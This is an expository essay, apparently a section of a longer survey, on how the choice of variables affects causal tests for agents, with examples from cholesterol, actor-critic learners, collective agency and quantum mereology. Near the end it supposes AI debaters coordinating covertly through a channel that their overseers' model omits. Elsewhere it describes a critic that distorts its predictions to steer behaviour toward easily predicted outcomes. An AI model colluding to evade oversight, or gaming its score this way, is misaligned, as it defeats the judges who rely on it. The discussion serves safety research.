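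*What is causal about causal models and representations?* (2025) considers a rule by which an action counts as an intervention on total cholesterol alone only if heart disease still depends on the total as it did before anyone intervened. Any other action counts as an intervention on both the total and heart disease. In Spirtes and Scheines's population, the risk at a total of 200 was 61%, so neither of the doctor's pills would count as changing the total alone. The rule protects the coarse model but makes it harder to test, since a diet that contradicts the model's prediction no longer counts as a test of it.

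*Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) uses total cholesterol to show that a coarse model meeting the condition may not exist, and interprets the conflicting medical studies as a sign of an invalid abstraction. *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations* (2025) aims to remove the requirement that total cholesterol violates, which it calls the abstract invariance condition.

*Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (Englberger and Dhami, 2025) distinguishes two ways in which merging values can be harmless. Either the merged values all have the same effects, or the causes may affect which group of merged values occurs but not the relative probabilities of the values within it. Total cholesterol would meet the second condition if, for any given total, the probability of each combination of HDL and LDL levels were the same under every diet.

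*Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (Lorenz and Tull, 2026) expresses most of these proposals as versions of one equation, in which applying a fine query and then summarising gives the same result as summarising and then applying a coarse query. Lorenz and Tull also write that there is no consensus about which version suits which situation.

### Several coarse models can pass

The condition rules out total cholesterol in the heart example, but it doesn't determine which of the remaining descriptions to use. Rubenstein and colleagues say they provide no criterion for choosing among the exact transformations of a model, and they deny that there is a "correct" model.

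The example of the blueprint, thermometer and reading shows what this means for agents. Rubenstein and colleagues prove that dropping a variable gives an exact transformation if the variable has no children or if nobody intervenes on it. A modeller may therefore leave out the reading, which has no children, or leave out the blueprint if they never intervene on it. Both shorter models correctly predict what happens to the variables they keep, but the test labels the thermometer differently in each.

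Englberger and Dhami describe all the coarser graphs that a given graph allows. A modeller may merge two variables, or delete a variable that directly affects at most one other and connect its parents to its children. A chain of three variables has five coarser versions with two variables each, three from deleting a variable and two from merging neighbours. Merging the two ends would create a loop, because the middle variable would be both an effect and a cause of the merged one. So even for the smallest example in *Discovering Agents*, the modeller has several acceptable graphs to choose from before looking for agents.

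### Agreement about mechanisms

These comparisons involve only object-level interventions, but the test for agents uses mechanism interventions. A verdict carries over from a fine model to a coarse one only if the two models also agree about mechanism interventions. The modeller can require this by including the mechanism variables in both models and applying the same condition to them. In the thermometer example, with the earlier numbers, this stricter requirement excludes a list that had passed.

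The list with only the blueprint and the thermometer has no variable for the public's temperature scale. When the public switches from Celsius to Fahrenheit, the designer draws a different blueprint, but the switch isn't an intervention in the coarse model, which predicts the same blueprint as before. Dropping the reading was harmless while the rules stayed fixed, because the reading has no children. But its mechanism, the public's scale, influences the designer's rule, so dropping the scale removes a cause. This list, which made the designer seem to want a particular kind of thermometer, is therefore excluded unless the public never changes its scale.

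The list with only the thermometer and the reading does better, because it predicts the right share of Celsius thermometers for all four combinations of scale and workshop convention in the earlier table. It would fail if the experimenter could also make the workshop careless, so that it followed the blueprint only 70% of the time. The share would then be 70% in a country that uses Celsius, but the coarse model would still predict 90% because it has no separate rule for the workshop.

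Even where this list passes, it labels the thermometer differently from the full model, because its mechanism for the thermometer includes the designer's rule. In the list with only the blueprint and the reading, the mechanism for the reading combines the workshop's convention with the public's scale. Neither of those responds to anything, so the labels still match the full model's. In these examples, the labels match if the models agree about mechanism interventions and no variable's mechanism includes another variable's decision rule.

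Lorenz and Tull come close to meeting the first of these requirements with a stronger relation, in which each coarse mechanism, and not only the model's overall predictions, must match some combination of fine mechanisms. The thermometer list without the blueprint seems to satisfy this relation, since the overall distribution of thermometers is the designer's rule followed by the workshop's. But the relation doesn't depend on whether one of the combined mechanisms is a decision rule, which is what changes the label.

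The agreement also has to cover the cuts that define terminal edges. Suppose the doctor's patients have low HDL and high LDL, and a pill swaps the two levels, leaving their total at 200. An experimenter who lists only the prescription and the total will think this pill cuts the link between them. But the pill lowers the risk from 80% to 10%, so the doctor starts prescribing it. Because the doctor's rule has responded even though the prescription seems to affect nothing, the test deletes the terminal edge and finds no agent.

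### What makes a variable usable

Kenton and colleagues ask for a clear way to measure and set every variable and its mechanism, because without one the variable's causal relations to others are ill-defined. A blood test measures total cholesterol, but "set it to 200" doesn't describe a procedure until someone says which kind of cholesterol to change. The total's mechanism has the same problem, because a rule such as "200 with the pill, 280 without" fits two different pills that lower different kinds. The correctness theorem assumes that the experimenter can install any rule, but this doesn't help if the rule leaves open what the experimenter has to do.

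The variable that is easiest to measure may not be the easiest to set. *Causal Models with Constraints* (2023) notes that LDL is very difficult to measure directly, so physicians usually calculate it from measurements of total cholesterol, HDL and another blood fat. LDL has the clearer effect on the heart, but total cholesterol is easier to observe. A modeller who follows Kenton and colleagues only on measurement, and keeps only what the laboratory measures directly, may end up with total cholesterol, which has no definite effect.

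Their advice that variables should be logically independent rules out listing HDL, LDL and their total together as a precaution. If both kinds are at 60, the total must be 120, so nobody can change the total while holding both kinds fixed, as leave-one-out discovery requires. *Causal Models with Constraints* offers a formalism that allows such lists by tying the total to its parts with a constraint instead of a causal equation. It also has an operation that disconnects variables from the constraint, so that a modeller can distinguish different ways of carrying out the same intervention. The causal test for agents has no such operation.

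Two summary variables can constrain each other even if neither contains the other. Beckers and Halpern describe a grid of 100 by 100 pixels, with one variable for the number of black pixels in the upper half and another for the number in the left half. The halves share a quarter of the grid, so if all 5,000 pixels in the upper half are black, at least 2,500 in the left half are black. An experimenter can set the two counts together but can't set one and leave the other free to take any value. A single count of black pixels in the two halves combined avoids this problem, and Beckers and Halpern show that it meets their stricter condition. A modeller who suspected that something was controlling the pixels would have to use that count, or another variable that an experimenter could change alone, even if the two separate counts were closer to what the controller cared about.

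## An actor and a critic: two agents or one

The choice of variables can also change how many agents the test finds. Kenton and colleagues show this with a common type of reinforcement learning program, in which an actor chooses actions and a critic predicts the reward each action will bring. The test finds two agents if the modeller includes variables for the inner workings of both parts, and one if the modeller includes only the program's actions and their results.

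### Six variables, two agents

The paper's example has no numbers, so this section takes them from the mouse on the icy floor. Suppose an actor and a critic together control the mouse. The actor chooses left or right (A). The choice affects where the mouse lands (S, for state), which affects whether it gets the cheese (R, for reward). The critic fills in a table (Q) that predicts how often each choice will lead to cheese.

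The actor's score, Y, is the number in the table for the choice it made. The critic's score is W = −(R − Y)², which rises as that number gets closer to the actual reward, R. Neither score directly rewards getting the cheese. The graph has a chain A → S → R → W, and arrows from A and Q to Y and from Y to W.

When the cheese is on the right 90% of the time, the accurate predictions are 0.3 for left and 0.7 for right, so the actor goes right. If the experimenter instead puts the cheese mostly on the left, the predictions become 0.7 and 0.3, and the actor goes left. The program behaves exactly like the original mouse.

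Algorithm 1, however, tests each influence while holding every other mechanism fixed. If the experimenter moves the cheese but keeps the critic's table at 0.3 and 0.7, the actor still goes right, and now gets the cheese only 30% of the time. So the cheese rule has no arrow to the actor's rule, and neither does the slip rule. Both have arrows to the critic's rule, because the critic must change its predictions to keep them accurate when either rule changes. The critic's rule has an arrow to the actor's rule.

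None of these arrows is terminal. The critic stops responding to the ice when the landing place no longer affects the reward, and stops responding to the cheese when W no longer depends on the reward. The two terminal edges come from the rules that set the scores Y and W. If the experimenter changes Y to one minus the number in the table, the actor switches to the choice with the lower number. It does so even if W does not depend on Y, but not if its choice no longer affects anything. Likewise, the critic responds to a change in how W depends on Y and R. The two terminal edges are not connected, so the test identifies two agents, an actor that chooses A for the sake of Y and a critic that chooses Q for the sake of W.

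### Two graphs accepted, one rejected

Now suppose the modeller lists only A, S and R. The critic still runs, but its effect is now part of A's mechanism. When the cheese moves, the critic changes its table, the actor changes its choice, and the modeller sees a decision rule responding to the cheese. This is the original mouse example with the variables renamed. The test labels A the decision and R the utility, and finds one agent. Kenton and colleagues accept this graph too, as an accurate but less detailed description of the same program.

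*Discovering Agents* rejects a third graph, which the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano raised privately in 2019. It has all six variables but treats the critic as the only agent and the actor's choice as a chance variable. Although the actor only follows advice, its rule responds to the rule for Y in the way that marks a decision, so the graph's labels contradict the experiments. The earlier one-agent graph also lacks a separate actor and critic, but its labels match the test's results for the variables it contains.

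### Whether the program tries to influence where the mouse lands

Christiano raised the third graph because it seemed to make a standard kind of safety analysis unreliable. Researchers had a rule for graphs with a single agent, which said that the agent has an incentive to control a variable as a means to its goal only if the variable lies on a directed path from the agent's decision to its utility. This rule gives different results for the landing place S in the three graphs.

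| Graph | Path from decision to utility | Is S on the path? |
|---|---|---|
| Six variables, critic the only agent | Q → Y → W | no |
| Six variables, two agents | A → Y for the actor, Q → Y → W for the critic | no, for either agent |
| A, S and R, one agent | A → S → R | yes |

Kenton and colleagues consider the first answer wrong, because the program is trying to influence the state and the reward "in an intuitive and practical sense". An experiment with the ice supports their view. If the ice starts to carry the mouse the wrong way 75% of the time, the critic revises its table and the actor switches from right to left. The mouse still lands on the right 75% of the time and gets the cheese 70% of the time.

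The rule was designed for one agent, so it doesn't apply to two. Someone who applied it to each agent separately would find that neither has an incentive to control the landing place. The actor would follow a bad table as readily as a good one, and the critic's only objective is to predict well. Kenton and colleagues conclude that researchers need a new concept of incentives for several agents, one that captures the joint influence of the actor and the critic. Until that concept exists, the less detailed graph is safer to analyse.

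Their advice about the recommendation system also applies here. They trusted this kind of analysis only when decisions were the only variables whose mechanisms had incoming arrows. In Christiano's graph the actor's choice is a chance variable, but its mechanism has an incoming arrow from the critic's mechanism, so a modeller who checked the mechanisms would know not to rely on the answer.

### The lists in between

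The modeller can also leave out just one or two of the scores and the table. The two middle rows below are not in the paper, but follow from applying the two algorithms to a critic that predicts accurately and an actor that always follows the table.

| Variables on the list | Agents | Decisions | Utilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q, A, S, R, Y, W | 2 | A for the actor, Q for the critic | Y for the actor, W for the critic |
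| Q, A, S, R, Y | 1 | Q and A | Y and R |
| Q, A, S, R | 0 | none | none |
| A, S, R | 1 | A | R |

Without W, the relabelling rule turns W's parents, Y and R, into utilities of the critic. Y is already the actor's utility, so the terminal edges now connect the two parts and the test merges them into one agent. But an agent maximising Y and R would write 1 beside every choice in the table, and the critic writes 0.3 and 0.7. The utility labels do not fit the critic's behaviour, so the correctness theorem does not support this verdict.

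If the modeller leaves out Y as well, the table has no children. The critic's predictions still change when the cheese moves, but there are no links to cut that would stop this, so they fail the second half of the terminal-edge check, as the archived blueprints did. The actor's rule responds to the critic's, but it would do so even if the choice no longer affected where the mouse landed, because the actor's score doesn't depend on where the mouse lands. The model therefore has no terminal edges and no agents, and the theorem does support this result because a model without agents trivially meets its assumptions.

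When the table is removed, the test identifies an agent again. Kenton had cited the actor and critic as a case where coarse-graining changes the number of agents, but expected it to preserve whether there are any. In the third row, the number falls to zero. The arrows between mechanisms in that row still show that the program adapts, even though the test labels nothing as an agent. The critic's rule responds to the cheese, and the actor's rule responds to the critic's.

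### Leventov's single agent

Roman Leventov thought one agent was the best model. He worked from the one-step actor-critic algorithm in Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's reinforcement learning textbook. He kept the action as a decision, but treated the critic's estimates and the actor's policy as parts of a single mechanism behind that decision.

His model fits that algorithm well. The textbook critic estimates how good a situation is, not how good each action would be, and the program uses the estimate only to adjust its weights after acting. The critic is therefore part of how the program learns, like the bandit learner's memory in the version of that example where the test found an agent.

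Modelling the critic separately is useful because engineers can change it separately. If an engineer freezes the critic's table at 0.3 and 0.7 and the cheese then moves to the left, the six-variable model correctly predicts that the mouse will keep going right and get the cheese 30% of the time. Leventov's model predicts that the mouse will adapt and get the cheese 70% of the time, unless the modeller treats the freeze as replacing the whole decision rule with "go right". Leventov's model works equally well for anyone who never changes the critic.

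### A person and a robot with one goal

The actor and the critic have different scores. The test has trouble when two agents share a score, as in the assistance game, where a robot helps a person whose preferences it can't see. In Kenton and colleagues' version, the person and the robot each make two decisions.

In a smaller version, which is not in the paper, a person wants tea or coffee and presses one of two unlabelled buttons. The robot sees which button and brings a drink. The utility is 1 if the person gets the drink they wanted and 0 otherwise. If the experimenter reverses the utility, so that only the wrong drink scores 1, the person has a reason to press the other button and the robot has a reason to bring the other drink. Both responses produce terminal edges from the same utility, so Algorithm 2 wrongly treats the person and the robot as a single agent.

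The first of the theorem's five assumptions, that agents stay separate, fails because both sets of decisions lead to the same utility.

Kenton and colleagues suggest a possible repair for later work, a condition called sufficient recall, which forbids circular dependence among a single agent's decision rules. The person's best way of using the buttons depends on how the robot interprets them, and the robot's best interpretation depends on how the person uses them. A single agent that remembered what it wanted would not need to signal this to itself with buttons, so the circular dependence suggests that there are two agents.

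The condition might also divide what most people would count as one agent. Someone who writes a shopping list in the morning and forgets by the afternoon what they needed also has a rule for writing the list and a rule for reading it that depend on each other.

### When a group counts as one agent

In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, Jørgensen and colleagues ask when it is right to merge agents. They point out that Kenton and colleagues offered the one-agent graph of the actor and critic without arguing why it was accurate. They propose that a group is a collective agent if a coarser model, in which the group appears as a single agent, correctly predicts what the group does. Unlike much of the philosophical literature, they don't require members to share intentions or understand one another's minds, so a market or a school of fish could qualify.

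To compare the models, the modeller first matches each coarse variable with one or more fine variables. No fine variable may belong to two coarse ones, but some may belong to none, as the critic's table and the two scores do here. The modeller then says how to translate values (τ) and mechanism interventions (ω) from the fine model to the coarse one. The coarse model is a mechanised abstraction if, for every mechanism intervention m that ω covers,

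P_fine( τ(V) | do(m) ) = P_coarse( V* | do(ω(m)) ).

Here V stands for the fine variables and V* for the coarse ones. The equation applies to mechanisms the same condition that total cholesterol failed, and it must also hold when nobody intervenes. If a game has several stable outcomes, each side of the equation is a set of distributions, and the two sets must match. In a strong mechanised abstraction, every setting of a coarse mechanism must also have a fine intervention that produces it.

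The actor and critic satisfy the strong version. In the fine model, the critic calculates the expected reward of each choice, and the actor takes the choice with the larger one. In the coarse model, a single agent takes the choice with the larger expected reward. The two models therefore give the same choice for every slip rule and every cheese rule. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that the coarse agent responds rationally to the reward.

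The proof relies on a critic that is accurate about both choices, but the critic's score, W, depends only on its prediction for the choice the actor made. Suppose the critic's table has 0.3 for left and 0 for right. The actor goes left, the prediction for left is accurate, and neither the actor nor the critic can raise its own score by changing alone. The mouse gets the cheese 30% of the time, although the one-agent model predicts that it will go right and get the cheese 70% of the time. So the one-agent description is justified only if something, such as an actor that occasionally experiments, keeps the critic's predictions accurate for choices the actor doesn't normally make.

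### Two players who want the same thing

Jørgensen and colleagues also give an example with a shared utility. Two players each choose 0 or 1. Both get 2 if they both choose 1, both get 1 if they both choose 0, and they get nothing if they choose differently.

A single agent making both choices would always choose 1 twice. But if the two players have settled on 0, neither can gain by switching alone, because that would reduce the payoff from 1 to 0. The two-player model therefore has two stable outcomes while the one-agent model has one, and the pair isn't a collective agent. Algorithm 2 would merge them anyway, because it checks only whether they share a utility, not whether they manage to act together.

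Whether there is one agent or two depends on how the players reason as well as on what they want. In what Jørgensen and colleagues call first mover rationality, each player assumes that the other will adapt to its choice. Both then choose 1, and the one-agent model passes.

First-mover reasoning doesn't break ties. For example, the person with the buttons and the robot have two equally good codes. If each picks a code and expects the other to adapt, they may pick different ones, in which case the person will get the wrong drink every time. The one-agent model passes in such cases only if the players also break ties the same way.

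The same reasoning can lead back to treating the actor and critic as two agents. Suppose going left succeeds 10% of the time and going right 70%. With accurate predictions, the critic's average squared error is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 when the actor goes left and 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 when it goes right. A critic that took the actor's response into account would output 0.1 for left and 0 for right, so that the actor went left, where the outcome is easier to predict. The program would then avoid the cheese, and modelling it as a single agent that seeks reward would not predict its behaviour.

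### Countries as agents

People often speak of a country as wanting something. Jørgensen and colleagues tested when this is a good model, using a simulation of five countries with 1,000 citizens in total. Each country votes on how much to pollute. A citizen's utility is

a·q − b·q² − d·(total pollution)²,

where q is the country's own pollution and a, b and d differ from person to person. The experimenters lowered the value that citizens placed on pollution, as a tax or a campaign might. They then trained a neural network to translate these changes into changes in the preferences of five imaginary agents, one for each country. Each agent had a utility of the same form as a citizen's.

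The simulation compared three ways of voting. In the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism, payments give citizens a reason to report their preferences honestly, and the country chooses what maximises their total utility. In median voting, the country adopts the middle vote. Under the third method, it follows one citizen chosen at random. The table gives the average error in predicting pollution, summed over the five countries, next to the error from assuming that the intervention changed nothing.

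| Way of voting | Error assuming no change | Error with countries as agents | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey-Clarke-Groves | 1.254 | 0.062 | 95% lower |
| Median | 1.248 | 0.142 | 89% lower |
| Random dictator | 4.645 | 5.077 | 9% higher |

Under the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism, the citizens' utilities add up to a utility of the same form, so each country is exactly an agent. The error of 0.062 comes from the network's imperfect learning. The median result is more informative because a single set of preferences was not guaranteed to describe a country that votes by median.

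The table oversimplifies the failure with a random dictator. In any one draw, each country acts on one person's preferences and so behaves exactly like a rational agent. But it becomes a different agent with each draw, and the network had to fit one set of preferences to all of them. Jørgensen and colleagues present the simulation as a proof of concept and chose simple assumptions over realistic ones.

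### Ruling out a collective agent

Showing that a group of AI systems is not acting as one agent would be useful for safety. Jørgensen and colleagues prove a first result of this kind for strong abstractions. A coarse variable is not a non-trivial agent if the fine mechanisms behind it never respond to any other mechanism and the coarse model keeps every distinction among the values of the variable's parents.

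These conditions seem to miss a case. Suppose the actor reads the critic's table in every trial and always makes the choice with the larger number. This rule stays the same whatever happens to the ice, the cheese or the critic. With only A, S and R as variables, the choice has no parents, so there are no distinctions to lose. Both conditions hold, but the choice still switches sides when the cheese moves, because the critic has rewritten the table. The coarse model is the same as before, and A is a non-trivial agent in it. The proof assumes that a choice with a fixed rule can vary only with the parents included in the coarse model, but here it varies with the table, which that model omits. The result needs a further condition to exclude such cases, such as requiring that the coarse model omit no parent whose own mechanism responds.

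The gap would matter in the use Jørgensen and colleagues have in mind. In some proposals for overseeing AI, two systems argue against each other so that a judge can see the flaws in both arguments. This works only if the systems are not cooperating. Each might follow a fixed rule and still coordinate with the other through a channel missing from the list of variables.

### What the modeller has to supply

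Jørgensen and colleagues provide a test of whether a one-agent description is justified, but someone must propose the description first. The modeller supplies the fine model, the coarse model, the translation between them and an account of how agents reason.

The variables in the fine model limit which groups the test can find. A modeller whose most detailed model contains only A, S and R has no critic to merge with the actor, and so can't test whether the program is a group. Jørgensen and colleagues remark that if individual minds are made of agents, as some philosophers have argued, then no level of description is privileged when looking for agency.

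Whether the one-agent model passes also depends on the translation. Suppose the experimenter can only give the two players payoffs that make choosing 1 better whatever the other does. Both will always choose 1, as a single agent would, and the one-agent model passes. The strong version requires some fine intervention for every setting of a coarse mechanism, but the modeller also chooses which settings to include. Jørgensen and colleagues deliberately put no further limits on the translation, because they think such limits have to come from the context.

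The test also does not determine which description to use when more than one passes. The actor and critic can be accurately described as two agents or as one, but the translation for the one-agent model does not cover interventions on the critic. An engineer who might freeze the critic's table needs the two-agent description, while someone who can change only the ice and the cheese can use either.

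## A world described cell by cell: whether physics supplies the variables

The people who modelled the mouse, the doctor, and the actor and critic all had a possible agent in mind when they chose their variables. They could instead have described the world without reference to agents. The forum critic who described the three policies with fixed weights also considered Minecraft, a video game set in a world of blocks, with several learning programs moving around in it. A modeller could describe this world as a grid, with one variable recording a property of each location, such as its colour. No location is an agent, because the agents move between locations, but the critic guessed that the test would label everything an agent.

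### Squares that seem to choose

The mouse's three squares already form a small grid. Suppose the mouse lives in a computer simulation, and the modeller records whether each square contains a mouse after the move and whether the mouse gets cheese (U), but not the mouse's choice. If an experimenter draws a mouse in one square, the other squares don't change, so there are no arrows between squares. Each square's mechanism is its long-run distribution, the share of trials that end with a mouse in it.

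| Square | Cheese on the right 90% of the time | Cheese on the right 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 25% | 75% |
| Middle | 0% | 0% |
| Right | 75% | 25% |

The shares for the outer squares change when the cheese moves, but Algorithm 1 has to test each square while holding the other's rule fixed. To test the left square, the experimenter can have the program fill the right square in a quarter of trials whatever the mouse does. At first the mouse gets cheese only if the left square is occupied, and in later trials only if it is empty. The mouse goes left under the first rule and right under the second, so the left square's share falls from 75% to 25%. U has no children, and the mouse stops responding if the cheese no longer depends on the squares, so this is a terminal edge. The same holds for the right square. The algorithm therefore labels the left and right squares as decisions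 and U as the utility, so the two squares form one agent.

The critic's guess is therefore right for every square that the mouse can reach and has a reason to care about. The relabelling rule applies here too, because the squares are children of the missing choice. The middle square is a chance variable because the mouse never ends a trial there, and a mountain that no player ever visits would also be a chance variable. Not every variable can be a decision, because a decision needs at least one child on the list, and a graph without loops always has a variable with no children.

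The grid can also give the wrong number of agents. Suppose a second mouse, which wants seeds, uses the same squares, and the modeller records only whether a square is occupied. The left square's share now responds to both the cheese rule and the seed rule. Both terminal edges end at the same square, so Algorithm 2 gives everything one colour and finds one agent. It would find two if the mice lived in separate halves of the grid, so the number of agents it finds depends on whether the mice share territory.

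### When no square is an agent

A modeller could describe the grid in much more detail. Suppose the program computes each location's next contents from the current contents of that location and its neighbours. The modeller uses the contents of every location at every moment as variables, and these include the mouse's memory. Each variable's mechanism is then the program's update rule. If the experimenter rewrites this rule for the icy squares so that mice slide the other way, the mouse's memory changes and the mouse starts to move differently, but the update rule everywhere else stays the same. No mechanism responds to any other, so the test finds no agents, as it did for the bandit learner once its memory was included as a variable.

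The Game of Life, invented by the mathematician John Conway, is a simple world of this kind. Each square is alive or dead, and its next state depends only on itself and its eight neighbours. People have built working computers out of patterns of live squares. Such a computer could run the mouse's learning program, and the test would still find no agent in the full list of squares.

The grid in the critic's example records only something like colour, so it leaves out the players' memories. The rule for the right-hand square might be that a mouse in the middle moves there 75% of the time, and this rule changes when the cheese moves. A causal test therefore identifies squares as agents when it uses the critic's variables and finds no agents when it uses the complete list, so it doesn't identify the mouse in either case.

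To do that, the modeller needs a variable that follows the mouse around, such as "where the mouse is", calculated from all the squares together. The critic reached the same conclusion, and asked how to find such variables automatically and ensure that interventions on them correspond to something an experimenter can do to the grid. "Put the mouse on the right" could mean moving the mouse, memory included, or deleting it and drawing a new one that doesn't know where the cheese tends to be. As with "set total cholesterol to 200", what happens next depends on how the instruction is carried out.

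Kenton and colleagues conclude that many machine learning methods suit only data from processes without agents, because the methods rely on the usual assumption that mechanisms don't influence one another, and agents violate it. But the assumption holds in the complete grid, even though a mouse lives there. A researcher who finds that it holds for some very detailed set of variables therefore can't infer that the system has no agents.

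### Russell's argument against causes

Fundamental physics resembles the complete grid, since the same laws apply everywhere and at all times. If it supplied the correct list of variables, the shorter lists would only be approximations to it. But the causal test needs causes as well as variables, and Bertrand Russell argued that physics contains no causes. He first gave the argument to the Aristotelian Society on 4 November 1912, according to *Where would we be without counterfactuals?*, Price's lecture for the argument's centenary.

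Russell's *On the Notion of Cause, with Applications to the Free-Will Problem* begins with the idea that the same cause always has the same effect. Putting a penny in a machine produces a ticket, unless an earthquake upsets the machine first. For the ticket to be certain, the cause has to include the absence of earthquakes and of anything else that could interfere. The more of the surroundings the cause includes, the less likely it is to recur. A cause that included all of them would almost certainly never recur, so a law about it would be useless.

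In Russell's view, advanced sciences avoid this problem by using equations instead of repeated events. For bodies that attract one another by gravity, the positions and velocities at one moment are enough to calculate the positions at any other moment, earlier or later, so the future determines the past in the same sense as the past determines the future. Russell saw nothing in such a system to call a cause or an effect, and wrote that "there is merely a formula".

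He attributed the apparent difference between causes and effects to how people describe them. A death can have many possible causes only because "death" is a vague description. If we describe the cause as a dose of arsenic and the effect as the state of the whole world five minutes later, one cause has many possible effects. This suggests that some of the one-way character of an arrow such as D → X comes from describing events coarsely.

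Russell accepted that people can make causal claims about what he called practically isolated systems, in which nothing outside happens to interfere. He thought that a wish and its fulfilment often form such a system. He also denied that a mechanical universe must lack purposes, since every wish would come true in some mechanical universes and none would in others. So even if physics contains no causes, mice may still want cheese, and a complete description of the grid is not evidence that they don't.

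The entry *causal eliminativism* in PhilPapers, a philosophy database, reports that Russell later became more accepting of causal terms in science. Philosophers now use "neo-Russellianism" for the view that causation is real but exists only at higher levels than fundamental physics. On that view, fundamental physics could not supply the causal variables even in principle.

### Nobody outside to intervene

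Interventions raise a similar problem. Judea Pearl, whose causal models the test uses, remarked in his book *Causality* that interventions disappear from a model of the whole universe, because nothing is left outside to do the intervening. The experimenter who moves the cheese is not one of the variables D, X and U. If the modeller adds the experimenter's hands and brain to the list, moving the cheese becomes an event that follows from earlier events.

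A programmer can rewrite the rule for a square in a simulation, but in a complete description of the physical world each mechanism is a law of nature, which nobody can change. An experimenter who wants ice to be more slippery wets it, which changes what is in that place but not the laws that apply there. This counts as a change to the ice's slip rule only because the modeller left water out of the variables. The mechanisms that experimenters change in practice seem to be summaries of omitted details like this. Kenton and colleagues require a clear way of setting every mechanism, and a complete physical description doesn't provide one.

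Nancy Cartwright answered Russell in *Causal Laws and Effective Strategies* (1979). She agreed that causal claims can't be derived from laws about which things go together, but thought people still needed them to tell effective strategies from ineffective ones. In one of her examples, an insurance company's customers live longer than average, but buying a policy is not a way to live longer. Russell's own account has the same difficulty. He accepted that night causes day because one regularly follows the other, but nobody could bring on the day by making the sky dark.

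Under James Woodward's interventionist definition, roughly, one variable causes another if some possible intervention on the first would change the second. The intervention doesn't have to be a human action, but it must come from outside the relationship under study. An interventionist can accept that a model of the whole universe contains no causes and still identify causes in a system such as a mouse on ice, which Russell would have called practically isolated.

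These replies seem acceptable as a defence of the causal test, but they don't provide its variables. Cartwright's distinction applies only after somebody has described a strategy and a goal, and Woodward's definition only after somebody has chosen two variables and decided what counts as outside.

### Dividing a quantum system into parts

The question is more basic in quantum mechanics, because the theory does not come with a list of parts. The state of a quantum system is a vector in an abstract space called its Hilbert space. The Hamiltonian, an operator that represents the system's energy, determines how the state changes over time. To describe a mouse and its surroundings, a physicist has to divide the space into one factor for the mouse and one for everything else.

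Combining parts is easy. Two qubits, which are quantum systems with two basic states each, make up a four-dimensional space. Carroll and Singh (2020), in *Quantum Mereology*, study the opposite problem, in which someone supplies the four-dimensional space and the Hamiltonian and asks which two qubits it consists of. (Mereology is the study of parts and wholes.) There are infinitely many answers. Two of them, in an example simpler than theirs, are these:

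| State | Qubits are the first and second digits | Qubits are the first digit and whether the digits match |
|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 and 0 | 0 and "same" |
| 01 | 0 and 1 | 0 and "different" |
| 10 | 1 and 0 | 1 and "different" |
| 11 | 1 and 1 | 1 and "same" |

Two qubits are entangled if neither has a definite state of its own. Suppose a system is in an equal combination of 00 and 11. If the qubits are the two digits, they are entangled. The same system can also be divided so that the first qubit is the first digit and the second is whether the digits are the same or different. The second qubit is then definitely "same" and the first is in an equal combination of 0 and 1, so they are not entangled, even though the system's state hasn't changed.

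A modeller can also describe the mouse example with different variables. One option is to record the mouse's choice and where it lands, and another is to record its choice and whether it slipped. Both distinguish the same four outcomes, and the test labels the choice as the decision and the cheese as the utility either way. But the choice has an arrow to the landing place and none to the slip.

### What the proposed criteria optimise

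Max Tegmark called this the quantum factorisation problem, and asked why observers perceive the world as divided into the objects they do. According to Carroll and Singh, he proved that choosing the parts that interact least gives a division that follows the system's energy levels, but argued that this is not the division in which the world looks classical.

The rule of least interaction can go wrong for two identical pendulums joined by a spring. A physicist can describe them by the position of each pendulum, or by the sum and the difference of the two positions. The pendulums pull on each other through the spring, while the sum and the difference do not affect each other, so the rule chooses the sum and the difference. But a cat can bat at one pendulum, and it would have to push both equally to change only the sum. A modeller studying the cat's actions would therefore need the positions.

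Jordan Cotler and colleagues looked for divisions of a quantum system in which each part interacts directly with only a few others. Most Hamiltonians have no such division, but those that do almost always have only one. Paolo Zanardi and colleagues at first defined the parts by what an experimenter can measure and control, so the parts depend on the experimenter's abilities. In *Operational Quantum Mereology and Minimal Scrambling* (2024), Zanardi's group instead chose the parts whose information spreads most slowly into the rest of the system.

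Carroll and Singh want to divide the world into a system and an environment so that the system behaves almost classically. Some states of the system, its pointer states, must stay nearly unentangled with the environment, and the quantity that distinguishes those states, such as position, must follow a predictable path. For each possible division, their procedure finds the quantity that comes closest to playing this role, starts the system with a nearly definite value of it, and measures how quickly two kinds of disorder grow.

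The first is the linear entropy, 1 − Tr ρ², where ρ describes the system without its environment. It is zero when the two are not entangled. In the simplest kind of interaction, where a quantity A of the system is coupled to a quantity B of the environment with strength λ, it grows at short times t as

S_lin ≈ 2λ²t² × Var(A) × Var(B).

If the environment responds to position, a system in a definite place hardly becomes entangled with the environment, because its position has almost no variance. A system in a superposition of two distant places has a large variance in position and becomes entangled quickly. This entanglement is the start of decoherence, the process by which contact with the environment suppresses interference between such alternatives.

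The second kind of disorder is the pointer entropy, 1 − Σ p_j², where p_j is the probability of each value of the pointer quantity. It is zero if one value is certain and one half if two values are equally likely. Carroll and Singh take whichever entropy grows faster, average the result over the starting states, and choose the division with the lowest average.

They tried this on two oscillators coupled by their positions. The score was lowest for the ordinary division into one oscillator and the other, and rose as random changes moved the division away from it. Because they began at the ordinary division, this shows only that it scored lower than the alternatives they sampled. It doesn't show that a search from an arbitrary division would find it, and they admit that such a search could take a very long time. They also fixed the sizes of the two parts in advance, and left out the division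 that decouples the oscillators completely, because they assumed that the interaction dominates.

Most Hamiltonians have no division that looks classical. Carroll and Singh calculate that pointer states in a pair of qubits with an arbitrary interaction would have to satisfy 45 conditions, with only four numbers to adjust. Our world's Hamiltonian is apparently an exception. They also find that energy spreads out positions less when it depends on the square of momentum, as kinetic energy does, than it would if it depended on other whole-number powers. This helps explain why position is so predictable.

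| Proposal | What the chosen division does |
|---|---|
| Least interaction, which Tegmark examined and rejected | makes the coupling between parts as weak as possible |
| Cotler and colleagues | lets each part interact with only a few others |
| Carroll and Singh | keeps entanglement and spreading slow |
| Zanardi and colleagues (2024) | keeps information in each part for as long as possible |

### Why the laws do not single out one division

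Stoica (2021), in *3D-Space and the preferred basis cannot uniquely emerge from the quantum structure*, argues that no criterion of this kind can pick out a single division if it uses only the Hamiltonian and the state. His proof is quantum mechanical, but a single pendulum illustrates the idea. With suitable units and small swings, its position x and momentum p obey

dx/dt = p and dp/dt = −x.

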